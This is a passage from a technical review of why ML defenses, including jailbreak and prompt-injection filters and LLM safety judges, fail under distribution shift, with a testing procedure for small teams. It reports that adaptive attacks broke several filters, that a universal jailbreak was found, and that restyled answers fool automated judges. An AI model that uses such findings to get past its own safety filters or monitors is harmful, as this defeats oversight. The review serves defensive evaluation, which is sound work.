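| Several robust losses | Human labels on CIFAR-10 | Some did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 |
| SCE and CDR | Clinical labels, at the end of training | Both fell below ordinary training with a validation-chosen stopping point |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | Informed attackers within the Lp ball | Weak against other attacks; less accurate on unaltered images |
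| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Invited attackers, with few refusals in real traffic | Experts found a universal jailbreak for one version |
| Output filtering in code | 15,000 adaptive attacks | Tested on secrets known in advance |
| Out-of-band control of an agent's actions | An adaptive attack | Small test; may block legitimate actions |
| KNN and GRAM | Wrong training labels and new training recipes | Either can fall below guessing in other settings |
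| Efe and Temizel's classifier for faulty products | Changed capture conditions | Slightly worse than leading detectors on unaltered images |

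## Causes that recur across the four kinds of defense

A defense may do worse in new conditions because those conditions are harder for every model. The drop suggests that the designers assumed the wrong errors only if an undefended model doesn't show the same drop.

### Harder conditions or a wrong assumption

A defense's gain is its accuracy minus the accuracy of the undefended baseline. When conditions change,

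drop with the defense = drop without the defense + fall in the gain.

The drop in performance without the defense measures how much harder the new conditions are. The reduction in how much the defense improves performance may come from overfitting to an error model.

The product titles studied by Rączkowska and colleagues suit this calculation because the titles and the error rate stayed the same when sellers' real mistakes replaced random errors. Ordinary training lost 8.26 points from that change. The table shows how many more points each correction method lost.

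| Method | Total drop in points | Drop beyond that of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SPL | 13.46 | 5.20 |
| PRL | 10.16 | 1.90 |
| GJSD | 9.65 | 1.39 |
| ELR | 8.43 | 0.17 |
| Co-teaching+ | 8.32 | 0.06 |

Most of each drop comes from difficulty, but SPL and PRL also show signs of overfitting. Co-teaching+ does worse than ordinary training by almost the same amount under both kinds of error, so real errors can't explain the deficit. ELR seems unaffected only because it gained so little under random errors, and its larger gain under class-conditional errors disappeared.

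A gain that turns into a loss is better evidence of overfitting than a gain that only shrinks, since very hard conditions can shrink a gain by pushing every method toward the same low score. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, changing the source of the errors lowered ordinary training's score by less than 3 points but turned Co-teaching's gain of 2.5 points into a loss of about 16.

Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B both did badly on the finance policy, but they differ on the same comparison. Llama Guard's F1 score fell by 0.15 and its base model's fell by 0.18, so difficulty can explain the whole drop. ShieldGemma's score fell by 0.19 and its base model's by only 0.01, so difficulty can explain little of that drop.

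For image attacks, an undefended network is a poor guide to how hard an attack is to resist, because its accuracy is often already close to zero. A network trained against the new attack is a better guide. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's network trained on L1 changes resisted most of them, so difficulty alone can't explain why the L-infinity network did so badly against them. Similarly, Fomin's probe did much better on the Jayavibhav prompts when it had trained on that source, so difficulty alone can't explain its poorer results without that training.

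A difficult task alone should push an anomaly detector's AUROC toward 0.5, not well below it. The many scores below 0.5 on surgical video and in class-split tests therefore need another explanation.

Some of the largest drops in performance can't be clearly attributed to designers' wrong assumptions. Young's new prompts may be harder for any filter. Nasr and colleagues searched much harder for attacks than the original testers had, and their results include no undefended baseline. The 12 defenses still failed, but it is unknown how much of the drop came from wrong assumptions.

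### How widely each cause applies

In the table, "shown" means that researchers isolated the cause or observed it directly in an experiment. "Plausible" means that the cause fits the results but nobody has isolated it.

| Cause | Label-noise correction | Adversarial training | Jailbreak filters | Anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defense relies on an unreliable stand-in for the error | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
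| The defense uses knowledge it will lack in use | Shown | Not a separate cause | Plausible | Plausible |
| Training and test data share a source | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown in some tests |
| Resisting one error increases sensitivity to another | Shown for rare classes | Shown | Shown | Plausible |

### Stand-ins for the error

A defense can't observe whether a label is wrong or a prompt is malicious, so it relies on a measurable proxy. Label correction treats a low loss as a sign that a label is correct, and adversarial training treats a small distance from the original image as a sign that the changed image means the same thing. Filters rely on familiar wording, and anomaly detectors rely on unusual scores.

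Each of these stand-ins has failed in an experiment. An attractor class gave wrong labels low losses. People saw a different digit after changes that stayed inside the Lp ball. Removing three suspicious words more than halved ProtectAI's false alarms. The surgical classifier was more confident about unfamiliar robotic instruments than about the graspers it was trained on.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of this problem, in which a network learns a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the usual test but fails when conditions change. In one example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did well on new images with the same arrangement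 but no better than guessing when the positions changed.

They also cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize each hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the share of patients with the disease differs between hospitals. A filter could likewise succeed by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from.

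Shortcut learning describes filters better than it describes label correction or adversarial training, because a filter learns its stand-in from examples, while the designers of Co-teaching chose the small-loss rule and the designers of Lp training chose the distance. Varied examples can break a learned shortcut, as when Liu and colleagues changed the policies that accompanied their training prompts. More examples of the same kind rarely help, according to Geirhos and colleagues. If the designers chose the stand-in themselves, they may have to change the method.

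*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, in which training is *underspecified* because it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on pixelated images.

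Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not why they all did so badly. The average drop of 56 points is far larger than the differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues likewise treat variation between models, rather than a uniform decline, as the sign of underspecification.

Their classifiers had no defenses, so underspecification is only a plausible cause of failures in defenses. Results from Krumpl and colleagues suggest that anomaly detectors have a similar problem. Two of their classifiers had almost the same accuracy, about 77.5%, but anomaly detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.90 on one and 0.79 on the other. These classifiers differed in training recipe as well as weights, so the gap doesn't show the effect of changing only the seed.

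### Knowledge the defense lacks in use

Co-teaching needs to know what share of the labels is wrong. In epoch T (the T-th pass through the data), it keeps this share of each batch:

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

Han and colleagues set τ to the true error rate, which they knew because they had created the errors. With 45% wrong labels, the method drops 4.5% of each batch in the first epoch and 45% from the tenth onward.

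They also tried other values of τ on MNIST. "Pair" errors in the table turn each digit into one particular other digit.

| Errors | Ordinary training | τ at half the true rate | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% pair | 56.5% | 66.7% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| 50% symmetric | 66.1% | 75.9% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| 20% symmetric | 94.1% | 94.9% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

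With pair errors, underestimating the error rate by half lowered accuracy by 21 points, but the true rate wasn't the best setting either. Dropping more examples helped, probably because it removed more of the wrong labels, until too few examples remained. Designers therefore need to know the best value of τ, which they can't get from the error rate alone. Still, Co-teaching beat ordinary training at every value in the table, so a wrong rate reduced its benefit but didn't eliminate it.

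Wrong information did much more damage to the forward correction, which needs the transition matrix. Han and colleagues estimated the matrix using a network trained in the usual way. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric errors, the correction raised accuracy from 76.3% to 84.6%. With 45% pair errors, it lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 6.6%. Guessing would score 10%, so the correction must have steered many predictions toward wrong classes. Pair errors are class-conditional, as the method assumes, so a designer can be right about the type of error and still do harm with a bad estimate.

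Evaluations can also rely on information that nobody will have in practice. Ma and colleagues note that many studies report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, but finding that point requires correct labels. On the eye photographs labeled by healthcare workers, Co-teaching reached 48.2% at its best point but 36.9% at the point chosen with imperfect labels. The difference was only about 2 points for ordinary training, so reporting the best point would have inflated Co-teaching's result much more than that of ordinary training.

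Imperfect labels can replace some of the missing knowledge. They are usually the only labels available for tuning, because correcting labels takes manual work (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, 2025). In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods for learning from crowd workers, each with 50 settings, on 35 datasets made from five collections of real crowd labels. Choosing the settings with crowd labels worked nearly as well as choosing them with correct labels, and better than using the defaults.

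These experiments also suggest that correction can work on human errors. Training on the workers' majority vote consistently ranked worst, behind methods that estimate how reliable each worker is. These are average ranks, so they don't show how large the improvement was.

Cleaning the tuning labels first may not help. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) found that a random sample of noisy labels worked better than samples "cleaned" by hand-designed rules, including one based on small losses. Using the small-loss rule to supply missing knowledge brings back the rule's own errors.

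Sheng, Sun and colleagues, in *CA2C* (ICCV 2025), tried to remove the need for an error rate, a selection threshold or a clean set of labels. Their method has four main steps:

1. Two networks train briefly on the recorded labels.
2. For each image, one network's two most probable classes become the candidate labels from which the other learns.
3. The second network's least probable classes teach the first which answers to rule out.
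4. A running count of how often each class has been a candidate gives more weight to consistent answers.

Across six tests with artificial errors on versions of CIFAR-100, CA2C averaged 58.6%, compared with 56.6% for the next best method and 20.4% for ordinary training. On three sets of web images, it averaged 86.4%, compared with 85.8% for the next best method and 61.9% for ordinary training. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with about 20% wrong labels, CA2C scored 86.8%, only 2.3 points above ordinary training's 84.5%, while Co-teaching scored 61.9%.

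CA2C shows that a method can do well without the error rate as an input. Its lead over the best competitors is small, and most of the competitors' figures come from earlier papers, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The designers still have to choose how many candidate classes to use and how to weight two parts of the loss. CA2C also assumes that the networks learn enough from the recorded labels at the start to make useful predictions. Consistent human mistakes could mislead it at that stage, much as they mislead the small-loss rule.

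Anomaly detectors can also depend on knowledge their users don't have. Krumpl and colleagues tuned eight of their 21 detectors on validation images that included sample anomalies. They repeated the tuning for each classifier, which made the comparison between training recipes fairer, but a factory that has never seen a cracked part can't tune its detector this way. SCALE, which had the best average rank, was one of the eight, while GRAM needed no such tuning. Nobody has measured how much worse SCALE would perform without the sample anomalies, so this is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of failure.

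The evidence for filters is also indirect. The best threshold for Fomin's probes varied widely between datasets, so a designer who picks it using the test attacks relies on information they won't have when a new kind of attack arrives. In adversarial training, the designer doesn't know which alterations the attacker will use. An assumption about those alterations is the error model itself, so this isn't a separate cause.

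### Training and test data from the same source

Using the same source for training and testing can hide a defense's weakness, though it doesn't cause it. In the example with stars and moons, a network that used position and one that used shape could both get perfect scores as long as the test images had the usual arrangement. Designers who choose by score would have no reason to prefer the one that uses shape.

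The clearest evidence comes from filters, where Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test exposed a weakness that cross-validation had hidden. However, drawing training and test data from the same source doesn't always hide a serious problem. The probe did almost as well on the SafeGuard prompts without training on that source as it did with it.

In adversarial training, the same attack algorithm often produces both the training and test images. This helped hide the weakness of k-Winners-Take-All until researchers tried a better attack within the same limits.

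Label correction has the same problem when designers create the errors themselves, because they test the method on errors that follow the rule they had in mind. A test on the product titles with only random errors would have favored SPL.

More elaborate artificial errors don't necessarily solve this. Ma and colleagues trained a network on correctly labeled images, then used the wrong labels it scored highest as false labels. DivideMix did well on these errors but badly on the clinical datasets, though the images also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

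Anomaly detectors are a partial exception, because their test anomalies usually come from outside the training data. The normal images used for training and testing usually do share a source, so tests can miss false alarms that a harmless change would cause. In AeBAD, real changes had only a small effect, which suggests that this weakness may be minor. Outlier Exposure also trains on sample anomalies, which inflates its test scores when those samples resemble the test anomalies.

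### Robustness to one error at the expense of another

Making a model resist one kind of error can increase its sensitivity to another. The strongest evidence comes from adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that the conflict can be unavoidable, and in practice adversarially trained models have lost accuracy on unaltered and foggy images.

Anomaly detection gets worse as the changes used in training get larger. The table shows the average AUROC of Krumpl and colleagues' 21 detectors on networks trained against L-infinity changes.

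| L-infinity training radius | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.8% | 0.873 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 0.834 |
| 4 | 63.9% | 0.803 |
| 8 | 54.6% | 0.706 |

The original network was 76.2% accurate and had an average AUROC of 0.891. Lower accuracy could explain some of the decline in detection, but probably not all of it. A network trained on images with altered textures was only 60.2% accurate, yet had a higher average AUROC (0.847) than the more accurate network trained at a radius of 4.

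Filters can involve a similar trade-off. StruQ trained a model to ignore injected instructions but also made it refuse harmless questions. This differs from the trade-off in choosing a threshold. It isn't inevitable, since later versions of Anthropic's classifiers had both fewer refusals and a lower measured rate of serious weaknesses than the earlier system.

Label correction mainly harms rare classes, as Ma and colleagues showed by making the tissue classes unequal in size. But it doesn't have to do harm when the labels are already right. None of the nine methods Rączkowska and colleagues tested noticeably lowered accuracy on correctly labeled product titles.

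A post-hoc anomaly detector leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so it can't make the classifier less accurate. Training a detector on artificial anomalies is riskier. CSI's training on rotated images helps it recognize other classes but probably also causes some of its false alarms. Khazaie and colleagues didn't test a version trained without rotations, so their results don't show how much of CSI's drop comes from the rotations.

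## Evaluation practices that reveal the problem before deployment

No single test would have revealed every failure described so far. The practices in this section catch different problems and require different amounts of effort, and some are easy enough to try before a team puts much work into a defense.

### An undefended baseline on real errors

The cheapest useful check is to run the model with and without the defense on a random sample of real inputs that experts have labeled. It directly detects a backfire on errors from actual use. On the three medical datasets with real label errors, Ma and colleagues found that ordinary training averaged 49.7% accuracy at the end of training and DivideMix averaged 38.8%. A clinic could detect a difference of that size with a fairly small sample. The approximate number of cases needed for each model is

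n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (2.8 / difference)²

Here p₁ is the accuracy without the defense, p₂ is the accuracy with it, and the difference is p₁ − p₂. Each p(1 − p) term measures how much a single right-or-wrong result varies by chance, which is greatest when accuracy is near 50%. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% level), and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). For the clinic,

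n = [0.497 × 0.503 + 0.388 × 0.612] × (2.8 / 0.109)² = 0.487 × 660 ≈ 320.

An expert who spends two minutes on each case could label 320 cases in about 11 hours.

The formula assumes that each model is tested on its own 320 cases, for a total of 640. Testing both models on the same cases usually takes fewer, because a case that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the cases, the term in square brackets becomes d − difference². With d = 25%, the clinic needs (0.25 − 0.012) × 660, or about 160 cases in total. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, it would still need only about 320.

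Small differences are much harder to detect. When Ma and colleagues used imperfect validation labels to decide when to stop training, ordinary training averaged 53.6% and DivideMix 51.2%. Detecting that 2.4-point difference would take about 6,800 cases per model. With 320 per model, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 8 points. A clinic that observed a 2.4-point loss with the smaller sample could still rule out a gain of more than about 5 points, which may be enough to reject a resource-intensive defense.

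If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 320 prompts will usually contain none, so a team testing a filter has to collect attacks separately. A baseline is also informative only if the attack is strong, as the re-evaluation of thermometer encoding showed.

### Holding out sources, attack families and kinds of error

Random splits can hide shortcuts that appear when a whole dataset is left out of training, as in the leave-one-dataset-out test of jailbreak probes. Fomin points out that the evaluation of TaskTracker, an earlier detector, held out types of attack but drew training and test prompts from the same datasets, so a filter tested this way can still benefit from recognizing a dataset's format. Leaving out one dataset has a different weakness, because another dataset may contain nearly the same attacks. A team should therefore run both tests, leaving out each dataset in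 turn and then every dataset that contains a given type of attack.

ImageNet-UA similarly reserves eight image attacks for the main score. For label correction, a team can tune a method on one kind of artificial error and test it on another. On the product titles, this test would have exposed the harm from SPL but not from PRL, which clearly did harm only with the sellers' real mistakes. A team can therefore use artificial errors to reject a method, but passing such a test is weak evidence that the method will work on human errors.

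The main drawback is retraining. Fomin's test needed 17 rounds, which is practical for a small probe but takes a lot of compute for a large guard model. A team that can run only two or three rounds should leave out the sources least like the rest. One round isn't enough, because the drop in accuracy ranged from about 1 to 25 points across Fomin's datasets.

### Testing on later data

Random splits also let a detector train on examples from the future. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that this was one reason why published Android malware detectors had F1 scores as high as 0.99. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

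1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in actual use.

In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They tested Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The first row of the table shows results from a random split of the apps from all five years. For the other rows, the team trained the detectors only on apps from 2014.

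| Test period | Drebin F1 | DeepDrebin F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Months 1–3 after training | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Months 10–12 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Months 22–24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Months 34–36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Months 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The random split also gave the detectors more training data, which may explain part of the initial drop but not the later decline, because the same trained detectors produced all the remaining scores. The decline was uneven, and both detectors briefly recovered to above 0.5 in the fourth year.

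A longer test can also change which detector looks better. The original study suggested that deep learning held up better over time. In the extended data, DeepDrebin did better in the second year but slightly worse in the third and fourth, and the two detectors had almost the same average over all 48 months.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 20% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 90 and raises 180 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.49. If 900 are malicious, it catches 810 and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.94. Kan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Drebin on data that were 90% malware. It scored 0.80 on a test with the same share of malware but 0.39 on one with a realistic share.

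Jailbreak detectors also get worse over time, though the measured decline is smaller. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 ordinary queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions lowered the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on human labels.

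Self-training works only while new jailbreaks resemble slightly older ones. If the detector mistakes a new kind of attack for an ordinary query, it will then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, and they simulate part of the timeline by sampling jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website. Their 5.5% therefore doesn't estimate what share of attacks a determined opponent would get through.

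If a team's data has reliable dates, training on the oldest data and testing on the newest takes little extra work. But this reveals only changes that have already happened, and holding back recent data leaves less for training. After the test, the team can retrain the chosen system on all the data and save the next few months of data for another test.

### Results for each class

A defense can improve overall accuracy while doing worse on the cases that matter most, as Co-teaching did when Ma and colleagues made the tissue classes very unequal in size. CDR had nearly the same overall accuracy (87.1% versus Co-teaching's 87.6%) but beat ordinary training on every class. On the chest X-rays, the three correction methods the team examined by class beat ordinary training only on the most common diagnosis.

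These comparisons need more labels but no extra training. A diagnosis that makes up 5% of cases will appear about 16 times in a random sample of 320. If accuracy on it is near 50%, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. Experts can label more examples of the rare diagnosis, as long as the team keeps those examples from distorting the overall average.

Checking many classes increases the risk of a false discovery. If a defense has no effect on any of 20 classes, independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect". A team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which classes matter most and checking any surprising result on a new sample.

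It is sometimes right to withhold a detailed result. The MLCommons consortium tested eight language models on 11 kinds of harmful request, using 24 original requests for each kind. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) leaves out each model's scores for individual kinds of request because the consortium couldn't yet give reliable margins of error.

### False alarms on ordinary inputs

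A team can measure false alarms without labeling every input by running a filter or anomaly detector silently on real traffic, as Anthropic did for a month, and having people review only the inputs it flags. Even before the review, the share of traffic flagged is an upper limit on the share falsely flagged.

The sample of ordinary prompts has to be large if the acceptable false-alarm rate is low. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 prompts. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the team needs about 3,000 prompts without a false alarm. The team should also count interrupted sessions, as D-SEC does, and compare answers with and without the defense to check whether it makes them worse without blocking anything.

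The survey *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that 20 of 28 earlier studies evaluated jailbreaks only by how often the attacks succeeded. A filter that blocks every prompt would get a perfect score on that measure.

The MLCommons results show why the false-alarm test should include harmless prompts that look like attacks. Across the eight models, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak versions than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including grading errors and refusals triggered by the form of a jailbreak. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates would help distinguish between these explanations, because models that refused those too would be reacting to the template.

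### Checking the attack and the judge

When an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test for image defenses that plants a known weakness and checks whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test image and keep all of the defended network except its last layer.
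2. Make random altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted ball and others exactly on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the designers' original attack on the new network. Every edge copy is a permitted change that alters the prediction, so a good attack should find one.
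5. Try about as many random changes. If they succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted weakness is too easy to find.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and it would have flagged 11 evaluations. Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defenses. The evaluations of the other two failed the test, and the team then broke both defenses. One of those two evaluations had found the planted weakness on only 4% of images because of a coding error. With the error fixed and a longer search, the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to 1% or less.

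The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly, but the designers had aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes found it more than 75% of the time. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defenses also failed the test. A failed test therefore shows that a better attack may exist, but the test can't prove that a defense is robust.

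Another weak point in tests of language models is deciding whether each answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, under attack, they did only slightly better than guessing on average. People labeled only answers that a fifth judge had flagged, which excluded most obvious refusals. The four judges would probably do better on a complete set of answers, but errors on flagged answers still inflate the reported success rate of attacks.

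A judge's false positives inflate an attack's success rate more when the attacker makes repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a popular attack based on repeated sampling benefited from such errors. The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. A reported rate of 60% would become 30% if only half of the flagged answers were harmful. This correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

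Automated judges can miss many harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of an answer could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Some deliberate attacks made a judge accept every harmful answer. A team should therefore have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers.

A team could also test its attackers by planting a weakness in a version of its jailbreak filter, for example by retraining it without any examples of one well-known style of jailbreak. Before the test, the team would have to confirm that this version misses that style. If the attackers don't find the gap, their failure to break the real filter is only weak evidence that it works.

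### Choosing a model under shift

Teams train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. If the validation data contain the same mistakes as the training data, this can favor a less accurate version. Suppose 15% of the validation labels are wrong because sellers consistently misfile certain products. A classifier that is always right agrees with only 85% of the labels. One that copies 70% of the sellers' mistakes, and is otherwise always right, has a true accuracy of 89.5% but agrees with 95.5% of the labels, so the team would choose it.

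Random errors matter much less, because no classifier can gain by learning them. This may be why crowd labels worked nearly as well as correct ones for choosing settings in Herde and colleagues' experiments. A team can find out which kind of error it has by having experts relabel part of the validation set and checking whether the ranking of the models changes.

Validation data from familiar sources can mislead in a similar way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied methods meant to help image classifiers work on new kinds of images. They compared three ways of choosing a version:

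- Using held-back images from the training sources assumes that new images will be similar.
- Leaving out one training source at a time assumes that new sources will differ from the known ones about as much as those differ from one another.
- Using images from the new source requires data that the designer is not supposed to have. The researchers allowed this only as a reference, with 20 tries per method and no early stopping.

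"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports that, across 45,900 trained networks, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than about one point. It concludes that a method is incomplete unless its designers say how to choose its settings. Held-back images from the training sources led to better model choices than leaving out one source at a time, even though leaving out a source sounds more realistic. A left-out source can therefore be useful for a final test without being the best guide for choosing settings.

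Later tests reported in *SAND-mask* (2021) show how much the choice can matter. Ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy on new sources when the researchers chose its settings using familiar sources, and 68.7% when they used the new source. The gap was 6 to 7 points on two of the seven datasets and about 1 point or less on the others.

Fomin's probes had a similar problem. A probe that used activations from the end of the user's message caught 43% of the HarmBench prompts and 71% of a set of email attacks. One that used activations from just before the model's answer caught 65% and 29%, respectively. A designer who tested on only one of these datasets would have chosen the worse probe for the other.

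A team should choose its settings and stopping rule before looking at the final test data. It should also give the undefended baseline the same number of tuning attempts, because a carefully tuned defense can beat a poorly tuned baseline even if the defense adds nothing.

### When held-out tests become the new target

Designers can overfit to a held-out test if they keep changing a filter until it does well on that test, because the held-out data then becomes part of the design process. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a model on the same 320 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. If the true accuracy is about 50%, luck can make that version look about 5 points better than it is. The bias is smaller if the versions make many of the same mistakes.

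Using a final test only once avoids this bias, but a public test is hard to protect. Maple and colleagues argue that companies can train on published prompts and tune their systems to a published judge. MLCommons therefore keeps its attacks secret and shares the details only with authorized reviewers, which means most outsiders can't check the results. Secrecy also doesn't keep a test up to date. The benchmark uses known types of single-message jailbreak, so a good score doesn't show that a system can resist new types or attacks spread over a conversation.

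Regularly replacing some of the test prompts makes memorizing them less useful. But if the new prompts are harder, scores will fall even for a system that hasn't changed. Evaluators can separate this effect from that of memorization by also running the undefended baseline and an older version of the defense on the new prompts.

Repeated red-teaming, in which people try to break the defense, can uncover attacks that no fixed test contains. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving the attackers details of the defense and having them make every effort to break it. The main drawback of red-teaming is its cost.

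Designers can also state the error model whenever they report a result. A clinic might write: "On 320 randomly chosen photographs taken at our two clinics this spring, the defense raised accuracy by 9 points, with a margin of error of 6 points. Health workers supplied the training labels. We have not tested other cameras." The clinic can then see that a new camera requires a new test, although the statement doesn't make the defense more robust.

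### A procedure for a small team

The cheaper tests come first, so that a team can reject a bad defense before paying for the more expensive ones.

1. Write down which errors or attacks the defense should handle, how common they are, and whether an opponent can adapt. Name the most important classes or types of request.
2. Decide how large a gain would justify the defense and how many false alarms are acceptable. Use the gain to calculate the sample size.
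3. Set aside a random sample of recent real inputs and have experts label it. Add extra examples of rare classes, and collect attacks separately if they are too rare to appear in the sample.
4. Fix the rule for choosing settings and the stopping point. Tune the defended model and the undefended baseline with equal effort, without using the sample from step 3.
5. Train on older data and test both models on later data. Then leave out whole sources, types of attack or kinds of label error. If the defense loses most of its benefit, revise it and repeat this step.
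6. Run both models once on the sample from step 3. Compare them on the same cases, overall and for each important class. Reject the defense if it does worse or if the results rule out the gain chosen in step 2.
7. Run the defense silently on ordinary traffic and review what it flags. Include harmless inputs that look suspicious, and check whether the defense changes answers without blocking them.
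8. If opponents can adapt, check the attack on a planted weakness and have people verify a sample of the judge's decisions. Then ask people who know how the defense works to break it.
9. Publish the result with its error model, margin of error and known gaps. After deployment, keep collecting labeled cases and repeat the tests on new data at fixed intervals, and whenever the users, equipment, underlying model or known attacks change.
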